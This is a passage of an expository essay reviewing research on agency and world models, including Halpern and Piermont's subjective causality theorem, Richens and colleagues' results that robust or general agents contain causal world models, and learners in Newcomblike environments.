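*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes this point about agency in general. It starts by defining an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. It then argues that whether a system meets these conditions depends on a frame of reference. For instance, we can draw a thermostat's boundary in several ways and attribute different goals to it. According to the paper, this conclusion should hold however philosophers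 eventually define agency.

If a system is an agent only relative to a boundary, and another agent has to draw that boundary, then a third agent has to draw the second's boundary, and so on. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises this regress and says a system that determined its own boundary would avoid it. But the paper doesn't explain how a system could do so, because it concentrates on how actions begin inside a system whose boundary already exists. The regress seems less worrying for Cartesian frames, which are ways of describing a world, because someone can describe a walker and the weather without first describing themselves.

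The preprint *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) separates two questions that a frame treats as one: whether a system is stable enough to have an inside and an outside, and whether its choices make a difference to what happens outside. It measures that difference by how much information the system's possible actions can carry into the future state of its surroundings. It describes two false positives. A system with only one possible action may look active but controls nothing, and a timetable fixed by someone else may look like a choice if the modeller wrongly lists it as an action. Treating rain as the weather's choice in the transposed frame is the second kind of mistake.

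Other recent work takes the boundary as given. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives a four-part working definition: goals, a policy generator, a memory and an *environment interface*, which is the set of actions the agent can take and observations it can receive. Starting with a fixed boundary is usually sensible for software, because whoever builds the program also decides which actions to give it. But the builder's list is unlikely to include every way the program affects the world, such as through the heat from its processor or the forecast of someone who has read its code.

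## Reading a world model off an agent's choices

The experimenter varied the ice and the cheese to find out whether the mouse was an agent. An agent's choices can also reveal its model of the environment, whether or not anyone designed it to have one. Some researchers infer the causal beliefs that would explain an agent's preferences, while others infer what an agent must have learned to perform as well as it does.

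### Preferences among interventions

Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, with some probability for each state and some utility for each outcome. In *Subjective Causality* (2024), Halpern and Piermont prove a similar theorem in which her preferences also reveal a causal model.

The model has two kinds of variable. Factors outside the model determine the values of the first kind, and a full set of these values is called a *context*. Each variable of the second kind has an equation that gives its value from the other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant, which cuts the arrows into that variable. Which variables are determined outside the model depends on who is deciding. The Federal Reserve can intervene on the interest rate, but a firm that wants to borrow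 must take it as given. The agent's acts are interventions and conditional instructions built from them, such as "if the patient has a fever, give the drug; otherwise do nothing".

Suppose a doctor is indifferent between giving a drug and giving the drug while also bringing down the patient's fever by other means. The natural explanation is that she expects the drug to bring the fever down anyway. Halpern and Piermont use this kind of indifference to test what an agent thinks an intervention leads to. The test is ambiguous if the doctor doesn't care about the fever, because she would then be just as indifferent to a step that kept it high.

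The theorem has five axioms:

- *Cancellation.* Suppose two lists of acts prescribe the same interventions in every possible case, only in a different order. The agent can't find every act on one list at least as good as its counterpart on the other, and some act strictly better.
- *Model uniqueness.* The agent has no doubts about the equations. All its uncertainty is about the context.
- *Definiteness.* After any intervention, every other variable has some value that passes the test.
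- *Centeredness.* Setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else.
- *Recursivity.* The influences among the variables never form a loop.

An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a causal model, a probability over contexts and a utility over outcomes under which the preferred acts have higher expected utility. For contexts the agent considers possible, the causal model is unique exactly when only one value ever passes the test. The doctor who doesn't care about the fever fails this condition, so her choices fit more than one model.

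The theorem covers single decisions, and Halpern and Piermont leave sequences of acts for later work. They expect causal models and nearest possible worlds to give different results for sequences. In a causal model, setting Y and then Z has the same result as setting Z and then Y, but with nearest worlds the order may matter, because the first step can change which worlds are nearest for the second.

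The agent in this theorem ranks interventions, so we can't use the theorem to decide whether an agent ought to think of its acts as interventions. Someone who takes one box from a perfect predictor may be indifferent between taking the opaque box and taking it after a friend has made sure that it is full. Under the test, this indifference means she believes that taking one box fills the opaque box. The theorem can therefore describe some one-boxers, but only by giving them an unusual causal model, much as Heckerman and Shachter's definition did.

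### Beliefs that experience may not correct

The axiom of model uniqueness is demanding, since people are often unsure what causes what. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, drop it and give the agent a probability μ(M) for each causal model M. When the agent intervenes and observes a result o, it reweights the models in proportion to

μ(M) × π(M, o),

where π(M, o) is the probability that M gives to o after that intervention.

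If every model the agent considers possible gives the result a probability of zero, the new weights are 0/0. To avoid this, Halpern and colleagues specify in advance what the agent would believe after each such surprise. They interpret these fallback beliefs as an analyst's description of how the agent would react, so the agent need not have thought about them.

One example is a British governor in India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. People start breeding snakes for the money, many escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. The governor's model can't explain this, so he has to revise it. The other example is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises each time, as the tribe expects, and nobody ever skips the ritual to see what would happen.

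The tribe is in what Halpern and colleagues call a *steady state*, in which the act an agent believes is best produces only evidence that its beliefs can explain. They also show that an agent may have neither true beliefs nor stable behaviour even after revising its beliefs infinitely many times. Some agents that predict themselves can likewise stay wrong indefinitely about acts they never perform.

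Preferences can therefore reveal a causal model that is badly mistaken. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make a related objection to theorems like those of Savage and of Halpern and Piermont. An observer may be able to assign a world model and a utility function to an agent that acts purely at random, but this doesn't show that the agent has learned anything about its environment. They propose starting from the agent's competence, which observers can measure, and using it to recover how the environment actually works.

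### Two drugs and a switch point

Two of the same researchers, Richens and Everitt, had already done this for agents that cope with changes in their environment, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). The agent makes one decision, possibly after observing some variables, and receives a utility. An observer then changes the environment by intervening on its variables. She may fix a variable's value, shift it by some amount, hide it from the agent, or apply one such change with some probability and another otherwise. The agent learns which change she has made. Unlike the mouse, which had time to relearn after each change to the ice, it must then make the right decision without practising in the new conditions.

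Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent's regret is low under all these changes, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of the environment. For example, suppose a patient has an infection that is either bacterial or viral. Drug A is right for a bacterial infection and drug B for a viral one, and the doctor scores 1 for the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. She can't test the patient, but she knows that 80% of infections are bacterial on a ward that vaccinates nobody, and 60% on an otherwise identical ward that vaccinates everybody. The observer doesn't know these figures.

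The observer tells the doctor that the patient comes from the unvaccinated ward with probability q, and otherwise from a ward where every infection is viral. Drug A is then right with probability 0.8q, so the doctor should prescribe it if q is above 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The observer raises q from zero, sees the doctor switch from B to A at 0.625, and calculates that 0.5/0.625 = 80% of the infections on the unvaccinated ward are bacterial. When she repeats this with the vaccinated ward, the doctor switches at 0.833, which gives 60%. The observer has learned from prescriptions alone that vaccination affects the type of infection.

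The same method can distinguish a cause from a mere correlate. If bacterial infections produce a rash, patients with a rash are more likely to need drug A. But if the observer tells the doctor that someone has removed the rash from every patient, or painted one on, the doctor's switch point stays the same.

Now suppose the doctor's expected score may fall up to 0.1 short of the best possible. On the unvaccinated ward, the two drugs' scores differ by 1.6q − 1, so she might switch drugs at any q between 0.5625 and 0.6875. The observer's estimate could be anywhere from 73% to 89% for that ward and from 55% to 67% for the vaccinated ward. These ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still tell that vaccination matters. If the doctor's score may fall up to 0.2 short, the ranges overlap and the observer may miss the effect.

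The general theorem likewise shows that if the agent is always optimal, an observer can recover the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its utility, including variables the agent never sees. If the agent has a small regret, errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the regret, and the observer may miss weak arrows. Conversely, Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with an accurate causal model can find low-regret decisions for any such change.

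They tested the recovery method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden binary variables. They compared its errors with those of random guessing at different levels of regret. This is a small test, since two variables allow only three graphs: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no arrow.

### What the doctor may not influence

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision affects its utility only directly, not through any other variable. Classifying an image or predicting the weather satisfies this assumption, but steering a car does not, because turning the wheel changes the car's position, which affects what happens next. The doctor satisfies it only because we scored her on whether the drug fitted the infection, not on what it did to the patient. Richens and Everitt say that the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect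 the results to extend to decisions that change the environment.

The observer must also know the utility function. In the example, she knows from the start how the score depends on the drug and the infection, and she recovers how the infection depends on vaccination. The theorem therefore shows that a robust agent's decisions contain information about causes in its environment, but not that an observer could discover from those decisions what the agent's own act causes.

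The theorem also requires that the best decision change under at least some changes to the environment, since an agent that should always do the same thing need not learn anything. It holds for almost all environments, except those whose numerical values happen to make a cause undetectable. For example, a variable that makes the payoff more erratic without changing its average doesn't affect which decision is best, so the agent's decisions can't reveal it.

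If a robust agent must have a causal model, its training data must contain enough information to identify one. The hospital's records were consistent with a causal arrow in either direction between severity and treatment. An agent with only those records and no further assumptions couldn't know which way the arrow ran, so it couldn't guarantee low regret if someone changed how the hospital assigned treatments.

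Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made a similar claim in 1970 with their *good regulator theorem*, which people often summarise as "every good controller of a system must be a model of it". Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem proves only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. A controller that gives the same response to every state would fit that description.

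### Many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues (2025) keep the environment the same and vary the agent's goals. This time the agent's acts change the environment's state, and there are finitely many states. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that act a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other.

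A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, so δ measures how far the agent may fall short.

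An observer can then estimate each P = P(s′ | s, a) from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.105 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 51, and about 0.01 for one that can handle depth 5,001. For any δ below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as the depth n grows, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue deep enough goals. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P = 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself.

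The observer again looks for a switch point. On the icy floor, an attempt to go right succeeds with probability 0.75, and here the agent returns to the middle square after each attempt. It first presses one of two buttons. If it presses red, it must succeed in at most k of its next 20 attempts to go right, and if it presses blue, in more than k. Blue gives it the better chance when k = 14 (about 0.62), and red does when k = 15 (about 0.59). An optimal agent therefore switches from blue to red at k = 15, and the observer estimates P as 15/20 = 0.75.

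The theorem provides no useful information about agents with goals of depth one, and Richens and colleagues prove that this limit is unavoidable. An agent that cares only about the next state can be optimal for all such goals while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. The doctor also made only one decision, but the observer could learn from her because she had to decide well under many different conditions.

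To test their method, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 acts, using records of random behaviour. At every depth and every amount of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition for any δ below 1 and the bound gave no guarantee. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice, though the evidence comes from one small artificial environment with ten training runs for each setting.

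Pursuing many goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with many changes. Suppose each state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X influences Y within a single time step. To plan, the agent needs only the probability of each combination of X and Y after each act. Those probabilities are usually consistent with either variable influencing the other, so an agent can pursue every goal perfectly without knowing the direction of influence. It would need to know the direction if someone intervened on X.

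### Coin-tossers and unseen states

The 2025 theorem covers only agents that never act at random and always see the whole state. Cifuentes (2026) removes both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons would reveal nothing about the ice. It would succeed half the time, because one of the two conditions must hold, and one half is at least half of the best possible chance. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 1/2. An agent that meets this requirement must favour a button whenever it is clearly better, so the observer can still find the switch point, although the error bound is larger than for an agent that never randomises.

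Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The red button in the example stands for every possible order of successes and failures with at most k successes, which is a very long list. His goals have only two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. On the ice, four successes in a row have a probability of about 0.32, one failure has 0.25, and five successes in a row have about 0.24. If an agent prefers four successes to one failure, but one failure to five successes, then P is between about 0.725 and 0.755. The error from such comparisons shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

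Surprisingly, Cifuentes finds that the theorem still holds when states are hidden, even if every state looks the same to the agent. He explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without ever finding out. Because it has no deadline, it can move at random after its first choice and still have the best possible chance of success. It only needs to judge at the start which alternative is more likely, and that judgement reveals the probability.

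This makes the result less surprising, because we assumed that the blindfolded agent judges correctly and did not ask how it could have learned to. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the hidden states. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

### Having a model and using it

In all these theorems, an observer asks an agent many questions and combines the answers. An enormous table listing the right choice for every goal would pass this test as well as a program that planned ahead. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that the agent's policy contains a world model. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or say what it knows in any deeper sense.

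Researchers who want evidence that an agent uses its world model have to look inside the agent. Richens and Everitt describe a study by Kenneth Li and colleagues of a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the language model. When they altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions that would never have appeared in training. This shows that the model uses its representation of the board, which its predictions alone could not have shown.

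The theorems also don't establish how an agent represents its own act. The agent in the 2025 theorem sees the whole state, so conditioning on its act and intervening on it give the same probabilities, as they did for the doctor who had examined her patient. An agent that follows EDT and one that follows CDT could therefore both meet the theorem's conditions with the same table of probabilities. The table has an entry for each act but doesn't have to include what produces the act, so an agent can have the table without representing itself as a cause of anything.

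Newcomb's problem falls outside both theorems for a different reason. Richens and Everitt assume that the environment's variables have the same probabilities whatever policy the agent follows, and Richens and colleagues assume that an act in a given state always has the same chances of leading to each next state. A predictor that examines the agent's policy violates both assumptions, because the chance that the opaque box is full depends on the policy. The converse result, that a causal model is enough for low regret, doesn't apply here either.

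### When the environment responds to the policy

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study learners in environments where the result of an act can depend on both the act itself and the learner's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each act. The learners are *value-based*, meaning they keep an estimate of the reward from each act and come to choose the acts with the highest estimates.

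Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, one that chooses only acts that are best given that the agent has that policy. Suppose a predictor reads the learner's probability p of taking one box, and fills the opaque box with probability p. Whatever p is, taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more on average than taking one, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both. That policy earns $1,000 a round, while always taking one box would earn $1,000,000. The learner can't settle on always taking one box, because it occasionally acts at random and would learn from doing so that taking both pays more.

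AIXI did better in the repeated game because its predictor foresaw each act. Here the predictor knows only the odds of each choice, so on any given round the contents of the box are independent of what the learner does, and the learner's records show no advantage in taking one box.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus case, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where it predicts he will be. Suppose Death knows the man's probability of staying and goes to Damascus with the same probability. The city he is more likely to choose is then the more dangerous one, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time.

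Suppose a learner faces this choice repeatedly, and each time has a 95% chance of picking the city with the better record. The city it favours becomes more dangerous, so that city's record worsens until the learner comes to prefer the other one, and then the same thing happens there. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some environments a learner normally can't converge to it or to any other policy.

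This greatly lowers the learner's chance of survival. If it stays with probability p, it survives a round with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 9.5% when it favours either city 95% of the time and 50% when it tosses a fair coin. An agent that represented Death's journey as depending on its own policy could work out in advance that it should toss the coin. In a mechanised causal graph, that dependence is an arrow from the agent's decision rule to the prediction. The learner's two running averages don't represent this dependence, and the theorems about world models don't show that a competent agent must represent it.
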